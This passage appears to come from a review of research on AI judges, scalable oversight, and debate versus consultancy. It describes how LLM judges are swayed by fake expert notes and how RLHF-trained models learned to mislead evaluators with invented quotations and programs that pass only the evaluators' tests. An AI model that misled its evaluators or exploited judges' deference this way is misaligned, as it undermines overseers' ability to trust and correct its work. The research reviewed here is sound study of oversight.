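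Other influences on a judge don't appear in the reasons it gives. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges choosing between two explanations from Reddit or two short stories. Each text had a label stating who had supposedly written it, or when. The researchers swapped the labels and measured how much more often the judge chose the first text when it had the more favoured label. The texts stayed in the same order, so a general preference for the first one could not produce a difference.

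| Labels compared | GPT-4o, explanations | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini, explanations | Gemini, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert or unknown author | 18 points | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Human or unknown author | 7 | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| Human or AI author | 4 | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| Written in 2025 or 1950 | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |

Each figure comes from only 100 pairs, so a shift of four points is a net change of four verdicts and could easily be chance. The larger shifts are more convincing. The study doesn't measure accuracy, so it can't show how many of the changed verdicts were wrong.

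Neither judge ever mentioned a label in its reasons, partly because the judges were asked why the chosen response was better, which invites comments on the writing. Even so, someone reading the reasons to check the verdict would have found remarks about clarity and completeness, and no sign that a label had affected the choice.

### A false report of an earlier review

A judge that can check the work for itself should have less need to rely on such labels. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested this using Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, as judges. The judges had tools to inspect about 980 attempts by agents at tasks from five datasets. The tasks included organising files, editing databases, researching questions on the web, working at a command line and repairing software. Each task had an independent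 check of whether the agent had succeeded.

Each judge assessed every attempt three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then had the judge assess the attempt three more times with a short note added. The note said, without giving reasons, that an expert had already reviewed the attempt and reached the opposite verdict.

| Judge | Correct verdicts reversed | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy without the note | Accuracy with the note |
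|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38% | 65% | 76% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 33% | 75% | 75% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24% | 46% | 72% | 68% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28% | 42% | 71% | 63% |

The paper's headline result is that the note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. That figure matches Opus's average across the five datasets, weighted equally. Results for single datasets range from 3%, for Sonnet on software repairs, to 77%, for Qwen on databases, where the note overturned 36 of 47 correct verdicts.

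All four judges gave up wrong verdicts more readily than correct ones, so their own findings gave them some protection. But three of them still became less accurate overall, because the judges were initially right about three-quarters of the time and so had more correct verdicts to lose. If the note had appeared only where the judge was right, accuracy would have fallen to 47% for Opus and 67% for Sonnet.

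On four of the five datasets, false claims of failure led judges to reverse correct verdicts more often than false claims of success did. On web research, for example, judges reversed 53% of their correct approvals but 14% of their correct rejections. Software repair was the exception, where they reversed 21% of correct approvals and 36% of correct rejections. Except in software repair, the overall rates may therefore overstate the risk that a false claim leads a judge to approve bad work.

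The experiment shows that such a note can sway a judge even when it has tools, but not whether tools reduce the note's effect, because no judge assessed the same work with the note and without tools. The main comparison also lacks a second set of assessments without the note, so some reversals may be ordinary variation between runs, though that can't explain the largest effects.

### When deferring is reasonable

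A judge that defers to an expert may be reasoning correctly. Suppose a judge is 76% sure of its verdict and believes that experts are right 90% of the time. If an expert independently disagrees, Bayes' rule divides the judge's odds by nine, which leaves it only 26% sure, so it should change its verdict. The judges could not have known that the researchers had made the expert up.

Sonnet's reactions partly follow this logic. In a separate experiment, it read a claim about which errors a failed attempt contained, then listed the errors itself. The claim had about twice as much effect when it supposedly came from an expert as when it came from another AI judge, and firm claims had more effect than tentative ones. But on the original task, a hesitant remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work still reversed 11% of correct verdicts on average across judges and datasets.

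Deference is harder to defend when the judge has already verified the result itself. In one case, an agent had to add 200 customer records to a database. Without the expert's note, Sonnet confirmed that all 200 were there and approved the work with 99% confidence. With the note, it found the same 200 records and wrote that the evidence "strongly indicates" success, but it deferred to the expert and rejected the work with 70% confidence. A judge that starts at 99% and trusts experts to be right 90% of the time should still be 92% sure that the work succeeded after reading the note.

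Brown and colleagues found that in most of the Claude judges' harmful reversals, the judge had reached the right conclusion and then overridden it. They had three AI models compare each judge's work with and without the note and assign the reversal to one of three causes. Overriding a correct conclusion accounted for 67% of Sonnet's harmful reversals and 75% of Opus's. In the others, the judge had invented support for the new verdict or stopped investigating too soon. The open-weight judges' reversals were spread more evenly over the three causes.

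These percentages come from a smaller set of attempts and include reversals on looser questions that have no independent check, such as the overall quality of the work. Three people classified 97 reversals on whether the attempt succeeded and put 73% in the first category, which supports the main finding. They attributed only 9 of the 97 to invented support, whereas the AI models had attributed 26 to it.

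"Overriding the right conclusion" also covers some close calls. One agent had to find musical instruments in a museum's collection and called a Chinese fiddle a "huqin". The museum calls it an "erhu", which is one kind of huqin. The judge looked up the same pages with and without the note, and both times it understood that an erhu is a huqin. It treated the name as a minor inaccuracy without the note and as a failure with it. Even without the note, one of its three assessments was a rejection.

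### Longer investigations

The Claude judges were more likely to reverse a correct verdict when they had taken more turns to investigate, though the correlations were weak (0.21 for Opus and 0.23 for Sonnet). For the open-weight judges, longer investigations correlated with fewer reversals (−0.12 for Qwen and −0.27 for GPT-OSS). Brown and colleagues conclude that telling the Claude judges to look harder would not solve the problem.

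The correlation doesn't support that conclusion, because the judges decided how long to investigate. Difficult cases probably take more turns and leave more room for doubt. The note may also have prolonged some investigations by contradicting what the judge had found. In the database case, Sonnet counted the records, saw that they were all there, and then checked again because the expert disagreed.

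Shi and colleagues did control how long their judge investigated, by changing the maximum number of turns for DeepSeek-V3.2. Raising the limit improved its scores on every kind of task they tried. Their judge had no misleading note, so the two results are compatible. Setting different limits for the Claude judges, with the note present, would show whether further investigation helps them resist it.

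The note sometimes led to better investigation. In one case, a judge could not open a web page it needed and approved the agent's claim as plausible. After reading a note that the work was incomplete, it found an archived copy of the page and saw that the claim was false. The three AI models classified about a third of the corrected verdicts as the result of new checks like this. In another 29%, the judge had deferred to a note that happened to be right, and in the rest it had reinterpreted evidence it already had.

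### Verdicts and confidence

Brown and colleagues measured changes in verdicts, so their results don't establish that the note made judges overconfident. Unlike most of the added evidence in earlier experiments, the note stated a conclusion without supporting facts. A judge might respond differently to an adviser who supplied real but selective evidence.

The judges stated their confidence, and the paper reports it for four examples in which a correct yes-or-no verdict became a wrong one. In the first, confidence went from 99% in the right verdict to 70% in the wrong one. In the others, it went from 100% to 82%, from 88% to 82%, and from 82% to 92%. In three of the four, the judge was less confident in the wrong verdict than it had been in the right one, but still much too confident. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so they may not be typical.

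*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) observes that most research on AI judges examines their biases and their agreement with people, and that measuring their confidence is a separate problem. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that judges' confidence was well above their accuracy even without a misleading note. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) treats a bias as a gap between confidence and accuracy within a particular group of cases, such as those where one answer is much longer than the other. Researchers could compare this gap in cases with and without a reviewer's note.

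### Warnings and other safeguards

Brown and colleagues tried four safeguards on Sonnet. The first was a single line warning the judge that any earlier review might be unreliable and telling it to reach its own conclusion. The second was a page of guidelines drawn from the judge's past mistakes. The third required the judge to cite specific evidence for every requirement. The fourth was a second pass that overturned any rejection that cited no specific failure. The last column below applies the measured rates to a judge that is right 75% of the time without the note.

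| Safeguard | Correct verdicts reversed | Wrong verdicts corrected | Effect of the note on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | −6 points |
| One-line warning | 5% | 12% | −1 |
| Guidelines from past mistakes | 8% | 13% | −3 |
| Second pass over rejections | 16% | 29% | −5 |
| Evidence for every requirement | 16% | 19% | −7 |

The starting rates differ from the 11% and 33% in the main results, so the researchers apparently used a different sample or averaged the datasets differently. They stress that no safeguard removed the bias and that the most effective ones also prevented many useful corrections. This understates how well the one-line warning worked. It prevented nearly three-quarters of the harmful reversals and, by this estimate, almost all of the loss in accuracy. Demanding evidence for every requirement was worse than doing nothing, because it prevented few harmful reversals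 but more than a third of the useful corrections.

The warning may work less well in practice, because the researchers wrote it knowing what kind of note the judge would see. They would prefer a safeguard that lets a judge accept an earlier review if its own investigation confirms that review. One option they did not test is to withhold the review until the judge has recorded a verdict and supporting evidence. If the review disagreed with the verdict, a person could then examine the case with both opinions.

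## People checking AI answers through research and conversation

A person who oversees an AI system may have to judge an answer they could not have produced themselves. Someone with no legal training, for example, might have to decide whether a chatbot has applied a rule of evidence correctly. They could question the chatbot or look the rule up online, and either would give them far more material than a short explanation or a list of citations. Researchers call methods for this problem scalable oversight, because the methods should keep working as AI systems become more capable than the people who check them.

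To test such a method, researchers need questions that the overseer can't answer but somebody else can. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a design called "sandwiching", which comes from Ajeya Cotra. The model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the model without the experts' help, and the experts then mark the results.

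### Conversation with a chatbot

Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version with questions that already had answer keys. One task used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions that often require specialised knowledge. The other gave people five minutes to answer a question about a story of about 5,000 words, too little time to read it. Participants chatted with a 2022 model far weaker than current ones, and later answered other questions from the same sets without it.

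| Task | Accuracy: person alone | Model alone | Person with model | Confidence: person alone | Person with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 57.2% | 57.2% | 75.4% | 54% | 80% |
| Stories | 48.6% | 59.2% | 76.8% | 38% | 75% |

People using the model did much better than people or the model alone, even after the researchers improved their prompts, which raised the model's scores to about 66% and 67%. Each human figure comes from only four people, because the researchers excluded one member of each five-person group, who had beaten the model without help.

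On both tasks, confidence rose by 8 or 9 points more than accuracy did. On the exam questions, this turned slight underconfidence into overconfidence of about 5 points. On the stories, people had been 11 points underconfident without the model, so the same change brought their confidence close to their accuracy. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, which may have limited their confidence.

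Combining several people's judgments made overconfidence worse. The researchers multiplied the probabilities that the four participants gave each option, as if the four had judged independently. When the combined confidence reached its maximum of 99%, the answer was right 81% of the time on the exam questions and 88% on the stories. All four people had consulted the same model, so their agreement was partly repetition, as with the copied web pages described earlier.

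### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Bowman and colleagues noted that participants cross-examined the model, asked it for individual facts and restarted the conversation to see whether it contradicted itself. If these checks explain why participants did well, that is encouraging for oversight. But Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and suggest that people instead answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest.

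On the exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a second dataset from the same researchers, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. On the stories, the number of messages made no difference.

This correlation is weak evidence for the explanation. Hard questions probably lead to longer conversations whatever strategy people use, so it doesn't show that questioning the model was useless. But a rough calculation shows that the simple strategy could have been enough. Suppose people knew 43% of the exam answers and guessed among four options on the others. They would score 57% alone, as they did. If they instead accepted the model's answer whenever they didn't know, and it was right 57% of the time on those questions too, they would score:

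43% + 57% × 0.57 = 75.5%

The actual score was 75.4%. The match is partly luck, since the model was probably weaker on the questions that people found hard, and people can't always tell whether they know an answer. For the stories, the same calculation gives 72%, about 5 points below the actual score. Participants could ask the model for a quotation and find it in the story, so some of their success probably came from checking the model's answers against the text.

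The strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't, and that advantage shrinks as models improve.

### Questioning a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues therefore chose topics that most people know almost nothing about: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, one on each topic. They gave a probability for each option, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and then gave their probabilities again. They couldn't use the internet.

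The researchers told participants that the model was usually but not always right, and taught them the questioning techniques from the earlier study. For each person, they picked three questions that GPT-3.5 answered correctly when asked directly and one that it got wrong. Half the participants read the model's arguments for both options before they began.

People were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer. The paper's figures imply the following breakdown:

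| | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People after questioning the model | about 82% | 37.5% | 71% |
| Accepting every answer | 100% | 0% | 75% |

Participants correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the model had gotten wrong. In 20 of those cases, the model gave the correct answer when the participant asked. In another 40, about one in five of the model's errors, participants exposed the error through questioning, by catching the model contradicting itself, working out the answer from what it said, or both. The researchers warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a model whose mistakes are consistent with each other, or one that deceives competently.

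The conversations raised people's confidence in the model's wrong answers, but less than in its right ones. On average, they multiplied the odds people gave to a right answer by about 4.5, and to a wrong one by about 2.2. Someone who started at 50% would end at 82% for a right answer and 69% for a wrong one.

Reading arguments for both options made people more cautious about the model. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference was not significant. On questions the model got wrong, those who had read the arguments were clearly more accurate. If the arguments made no difference when the model was right, the advantage on its errors was about 16 points, though this comparison was not planned in advance.

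The same group had a worse Brier score, 0.376 against 0.329. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to the other group's greater trust in the model, which was usually right. Even 0.329 is unimpressive, because on Brier's original scale, which they probably used, anyone who gave every answer from the model a 75% chance of being right would have scored 0.375.

### Why deference is hard to beat

Accepting every answer takes no skill and catches no errors, yet its accuracy always equals the model's. To beat it on questions with two options, a person has to gain more by overruling wrong answers than they lose by overruling right ones:

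accuracy = a × (1 − f) + (1 − a) × s

A person who checks a model's answers will be more accurate than one who accepts them all only if s / f is greater than a / (1 − a), where a is the model's accuracy, f is the share of its right answers that the person overrules, and s is the share of its wrong answers that the person overrules. With a model that is right 75% of the time, the person must be more than three times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. At 90% accuracy they must be more than nine times as likely, and at 99% more than ninety-nine times.

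Participants in the first study overruled 37.5% of wrong answers and about 18% of right ones. With a model that was right half the time, the same rates would give an accuracy of about 60%, ten points higher than accepting every answer. Many experiments on debate and consultancy used advisers that argued for the wrong answer half the time, which made it easy to do better than always accepting the adviser's answer. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which a method with human judges had outperformed a strong model that chose its own answer and argued for it.

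The harm done by each kind of mistake matters to an overseer, as well as accuracy. The participants caught 72 errors and wrongly overruled about 100 right answers. This made the outcome worse if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, but better if approving a wrong answer does twice as much harm as rejecting a right one.

### Twenty minutes of research

The second study gave people more time and better sources. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to judge 48 questions each over several weeks. The questions covered surgery, the two areas of law and Lojban translation. Participants first gave a probability for each option. They then read a long answer by GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and gave new probabilities. They gave probabilities a third time after searching the web for about 20 minutes without help from chatbots.

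Half the participants also received a list of points to research, written by the same model. One question was how to translate "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" into Lojban. The model's answer depended on which of two words means "cry" and which means "scream", and its list included looking up both.

The research did not help people score higher than the model. Accuracy was 74% without the list and 73% with it, and ten people who researched the questions without seeing any AI answer also scored 73%. Two of these ten scored 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the model's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%.

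Scores varied much less in the main group without the list, with a standard deviation of 4 points compared with 12 among the ten. If each answer had independently had a 74% chance of being correct, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 6 points. Such similar scores suggest that most people ended up with the model's answer to most questions.

Participants grew more confident in the model's answers after their research, including the wrong ones. The paper shows this in a graph but doesn't give separate figures for right and wrong answers. A rough estimate of the change from the first probability to the last is possible for each, using the paper's figures for the average change over all questions and the difference between right and wrong answers. The table applies this estimate to someone who began at 50%.

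| | Final confidence when the model was right | Final confidence when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Without the list | 88% | 78% |
| With the list | 85% | 78% |

Confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so people had learned something about which answers to trust. But after 20 minutes of research, the typical participant was slightly more than 75% confident in wrong answers. Someone who did no research but knew that the model was right 75% of the time would have given every answer 75%.

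The list of research points made people less confident in right answers but not in wrong ones. Experts who reviewed the lists thought only about 40% of the points would lead a layperson in a useful direction, so a better list might have helped. In the first wave of 67 participants, those with the list were significantly less accurate, by 2 points. The difference disappeared in the second wave, when the researchers paid $15 for each correct answer, but that wave had only 39 people. Even with the bonus, people became more confident in the model's wrong answers.

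Recchia and colleagues attribute the added confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. They suggest that participants became more confident in an answer whenever they found support for any of its claims. A long wrong answer usually contains many true statements for a reader to confirm.

The experiment doesn't isolate this cause. Ordinary web pages may also mislead people on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, so people might have reached the same wrong conclusion without seeing the model's answer. The researchers could test this by comparing how often people chose the model's wrong option on those questions with and without seeing its answer. They had a group without AI help, but ten people are too few for a reliable comparison.

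### Sources without a verdict

Both studies used models from 2023. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested a newer system at Google DeepMind and found a way to overcome people's deference to AI. They built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about them and gives a verdict. On 1,918 sentences from real Gemini answers, it was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote of several people.

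The researchers ran the AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and used the agreement between its verdicts as its confidence. They accepted its verdict when confidence was above 62% and sent the other 280 sentences to people. The fact-checker was right on 60.5% of those sentences and a majority vote of people was right on 71.3%, so sending them to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

When people could also see the AI's search results and chosen quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. This implies people were right on about 85% of the doubtful sentences. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on the same sentences, so the gain may be a little smaller on new ones.

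Showing people the AI's explanation, confidence and verdict made them rely on the AI too much. Showing only the sources helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, which agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding that adding an explanation removed most of the protection that sources gave. As people got better at the task, however, the sources stopped helping, and help that pushed people towards a verdict made them less accurate.

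*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast when people checked facts that an AI had extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the extracted answers were wrong. Some participants had the whole article, some three passages from it, and some a language model's explanation. Passages and explanations both made checking faster, and people stayed confident with either. Those with passages judged the answers about as accurately as those with the whole article, but those with explanations accepted more answers and caught fewer errors.

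The passages helped even though the search program had picked them for their similarity to the AI's answer. Selecting passages this way is less risky within a single article than on the open web. If the AI names the wrong country, for example, no passage in the article will confirm it, and a passage about the study's location may well include the right one.

*Show me the evidence* (2026) reports that in a fact-checking experiment with 208 people, those who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to use the underlying evidence. If that pattern is general, the people who trust the AI most, and so are most likely to miss its errors, are also the least likely to look at the evidence that would reveal them.

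### Training on approval

In all these experiments, the model gave wrong answers either by accident or because the researchers had asked for them. Training can also affect how convincing wrong answers are. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and train the first model to produce answers that the second model rates highly. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers that look right, the training rewards such answers.

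Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured the effect on small models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). A model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, who could consult the text, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. For programming problems, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests.

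The researchers trained two versions of the reading model, one using predicted ratings of arguments about such texts and one using predicted ratings of general chatbot answers. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written simple tests.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate: before training | After | Wrong outputs approved: before training | After |
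|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general ratings | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more of the trained models' outputs, although those outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. With the first reading model, their judgments were less accurate than chance. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, so they had not become careless.

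The reading models invented evidence even before training, but some of it was nonsensical or supported the other answer. After training, the invented evidence was more persuasive. On a question about open-access publishing, the trained model made up quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The model also chose passages that evaluators could find in the text and that seemed to support a wrong answer. Its arguments contradicted themselves less often, and self-contradiction was the warning sign that had helped GPT-3.5's questioners.

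The trained programming model wrote wrong programs that passed every test the evaluators thought of. One passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full test set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model's wrong programs were also more tangled, so evaluators had to rely on tests instead of reading the code. Running a program helps an overseer catch its errors only if the tests cover the cases where it fails.

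Evaluators more often said they were 100% sure of a wrong answer on the reading questions after the training, and 75% sure of one on the programs. Wen and colleagues advise caution about these figures because their payments discouraged people from admitting doubt. For programs, a correct judgment earned $9 at 100% confidence and $4 at 75%, while a wrong one earned $1 and $2 respectively. Someone who thought a program 55% likely to work would expect to earn $5.40 by claiming certainty and $3.10 by saying 75%, so the approval rates are better evidence than the confidence ratings.

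Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the training on reading questions. The model that predicted ratings never saw the text, so its predictions couldn't reflect whether an answer was correct. The model in training saw only the opening of each text, and GPT-4o estimated that 86–88% of these fragments didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to write answers that sounded correct.

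When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full text, used a newer model and had it reason before answering, training on general ratings raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they went back to the shortened texts, accuracy stayed near chance. They did not repeat the human evaluation, retrain the programming model or test the other reading reward. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short, and they think this could explain part of the programming result but probably not most of it. Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the information deliberately, to imitate human judges who lack time to read a long text.

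Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead. They dispute that ordinary training produced the effect in this experiment, and their objection is convincing for the reading questions. But it does not change how people judged the answers. The evaluators had the whole text and still approved about two-thirds of the wrong answers from models that had learned to sound right without being able to check their answers.

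## One AI adviser compared with two opposing ones

A person who questions a chatbot about its answer mostly hears the case for that answer. Reminding them that there is another side may not be enough. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) tested how well people allow for arguments they know are missing.

### Knowing that a side is missing

In the main experiment, 137 students read about six legal disputes. In one, a union representative sued a drugstore for false arrest after the manager had him handcuffed for talking to employees on the shop floor. Some students acted as jurors, who read a neutral summary and both sides' arguments and then voted. The others read the summary alone or with one side's arguments, and predicted how many of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff. The jurors made the same prediction about each other. Everyone also gave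 a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number, so a narrower range means more confidence.

The researchers tried to make it easy for readers who saw only one side to allow for the other. They repeatedly told these readers that the jurors had seen more. The missing arguments were also easy to guess, because they used only facts from the summary.

| Arguments read | Average prediction (votes out of 20) | Average error | Width of 90% range |
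|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's only | 12.3 | 4.4 votes | 10.5 votes |
| Defendant's only | 9.5 | 3.6 | 10.3 |
| Both | 11.3 | 3.6 | 11.1 |

One-sided readers leaned towards the side they had read. They were more confident than the jurors but no more accurate. The difference in confidence was small, less than one vote in a range of about eleven. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that the ranges contained the true number about 70% of the time for one-sided readers and 80% for jurors, so both groups were probably overconfident, and the one-sided readers more so. This calculation assumes that errors follow a bell curve and that each guess lies in the middle of its range.

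Most people seem to know that seeing both sides should make them more confident, since 60% of those asked in a later experiment said that it would. Participants also expected the missing arguments to be only slightly weaker than the ones they had read. Brenner and colleagues conclude that people fail to consider the other side carefully, even when they know it exists and would rate it fairly. They also argue that confidence depends mainly on how consistent the available information is. Arguments from one side fit together, so people who read only those are more sure than people who read conflicting arguments from both sides. This would also explain Oskamp's result, since each instalment of the young man's life generally agreed with the previous ones.

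A simple question reduced the bias. Before making their prediction, some students had to say whether they expected the other side's arguments to be stronger or weaker. The gap between the predictions of students who had read opposite sides then fell from about seven votes to about three. Brenner and colleagues do not report whether the question also made students less confident.

### Debates about COVID-19

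Debate also gives the judge the other side's arguments. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018, hoping that a convincing lie would be harder to maintain than to refute. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues compared it with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer and the judge can ask questions. Judges were more accurate with debate in that experiment and in one that Akbir Khan and colleagues published in 2024. But in both studies the advisers could read a passage that the judge could not. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can read the passage too. Some of the advantage therefore came from advisers quoting text that the judge lacked.

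In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people in the United States to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half the participants already held mainstream views about the disease and half held sceptical ones. The advisers were copies of GPT-4o that received relevant sources and cited them. In a debate, one adviser argued that the claim was true and the other that it was false. In a consultancy, a single adviser argued for a side chosen at random, so it was wrong about half the time.

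| Judges | Accuracy before debate | After | Accuracy before consultancy | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate, unlike consultancy, made judges more accurate. Its advantage over consultancy is clear only for the mainstream judges, who gave up a correct answer in 23% of consultancies and 9% of debates. Among sceptics, the final difference of 4.7 points could easily be due to chance.

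Consultancy also raised people's confidence in their mistakes more than debate did. When mainstream judges began with a wrong answer and kept it, their confidence rose by 20.0 after a consultancy and 9.9 after a debate. Rahman and colleagues print these figures with a percent sign, but they appear to be points on the 0–100 confidence scale.

The judges' Brier score (lower is better) was 0.335 after consultancy and 0.231 after debate. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so judges did worse than that after consultancy and only slightly better after debate. The difference in accuracy directly explains only about 0.03 of the 0.10 gap, so most of the gap must come from better calibration or discrimination. Judges were still overconfident after both consultancy and debate, especially when they stated more than 80% confidence.

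### Debates about unfamiliar subjects

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used scientific and technical topics that few people know well, such as exoplanets and mirror molecules. Each person chose between two statements, saw one debate or consultancy by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

| | Accuracy before | After | Confidence before | After | Gap before | After |
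|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy (80 people) | 51% | 49% | 57 | 73 | 6 points | 25 points |
| Debate (92 people) | 41% | 58% | 58 | 68 | 17 points | 10 points |

Consultancy made people much more confident but no more accurate, which closely resembles Oskamp's result. Debate also raised confidence, but raised accuracy more. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are approximate because participants rated their confidence from "not at all" to "extremely" confident instead of giving a probability.

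The debate group happened to start with lower accuracy, which left it more room to improve, and the final difference of nine points between the groups could be chance. The answers that people changed are better evidence. After a debate, 19 of the 54 people who had been wrong switched to the right answer, and only 4 of the 38 who had been right switched away from it. After a consultancy, 16 of the 39 people who had been wrong switched, as did 18 of the 41 who had been right. Consultancy therefore changed people's minds about equally often whether they had been right or wrong, while debate mostly changed the minds of people who had been wrong.

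One of the debates suggests why. The question was whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only funded research and then lost interest. The adviser defending the false answer argued that there was no working aircraft to ban. Its opponent pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. A judge who heard only the first adviser would have had to think of Concorde on their own.

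After reading a debate, people were more often correct when they were more confident, but they were still overconfident. In a larger group who had read debates, 61% of all answers were correct, compared with 75% of answers given with at least 85% confidence. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no subject experts checked them, so a few of the answers they counted as correct may be disputable.

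### An adviser that is usually right

Both experiments gave the consultant the wrong answer about half the time. A deployed model chooses its own answer and is usually right, so critics object that these experiments make consultancy look worse than it is. The results by Rahman and colleagues make it possible to estimate how much this matters. When the consultant was right, judges' accuracy rose from 62% to 84%. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell from 61% to 37%. If people reacted in the same way to a consultant that was right a share *a* of the time, their accuracy would be:

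accuracy = 0.84 × a + 0.37 × (1 − a)

If the consultant is right more than about 70% of the time, this is higher than the 70% that judges achieved with debate. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports a quiz experiment with similar results. People working alone answered 70% of the questions correctly. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the chat, they got 82% right when it argued for the correct answer and 55% when it argued for the wrong one. By the same calculation, the adviser would help on average if it was right more than about 55% of the time.

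The objection is therefore correct about average accuracy, but an overseer also has to catch errors. The table applies the rates from the COVID-19 experiment to 100 answers from a model that is right 90% of the time. It assumes that debate judges are equally accurate on the model's right and wrong answers.

| Method | Right answers rejected (of 90) | Wrong answers caught (of 10) | Overall accuracy |
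|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every answer | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| Consultancy | 14 | 4 | 79% |
| Debate | 27 | 7 | 70% |

Debate catches about three more errors than consultancy but rejects about twelve more right answers. It is the better choice only if approving a wrong answer does at least roughly four times as much harm as rejecting a right one. In practice, people who knew that a consultant was usually right would probably follow it more often, which would raise their overall accuracy but make them miss more of its errors.

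Another reply is that consultancy describes how people already use AI. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. The experiments exaggerate how often the adviser is wrong, but they still show what can happen when it is. However, a model told to defend a wrong answer may argue differently from one that has made a mistake.

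### Advisers that are always wrong

A single AI adviser's value depends on how often it is right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people can judge this. Students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The adviser argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, depending on the student's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer. The instructions warned that the adviser might not always be correct.

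Students learned the correct answer after each conversation in the first experiment but not in the second. The table gives the share of students who adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Adviser's record | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not reduce the adviser's influence. A third experiment, which assigned feedback at random, confirmed this. At the end, the adviser argued for the wrong answer to the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. With feedback, 67% of students gave in to an adviser that had always been right and 21% to one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which did not differ significantly.

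The third experiment also isolated the effect of the adviser's arguments. Some students had a conversation with the adviser, while others saw only a one-line message stating its answer. Of those who had the conversation, 42% adopted the wrong answer, compared with 17% of those who saw only the message.

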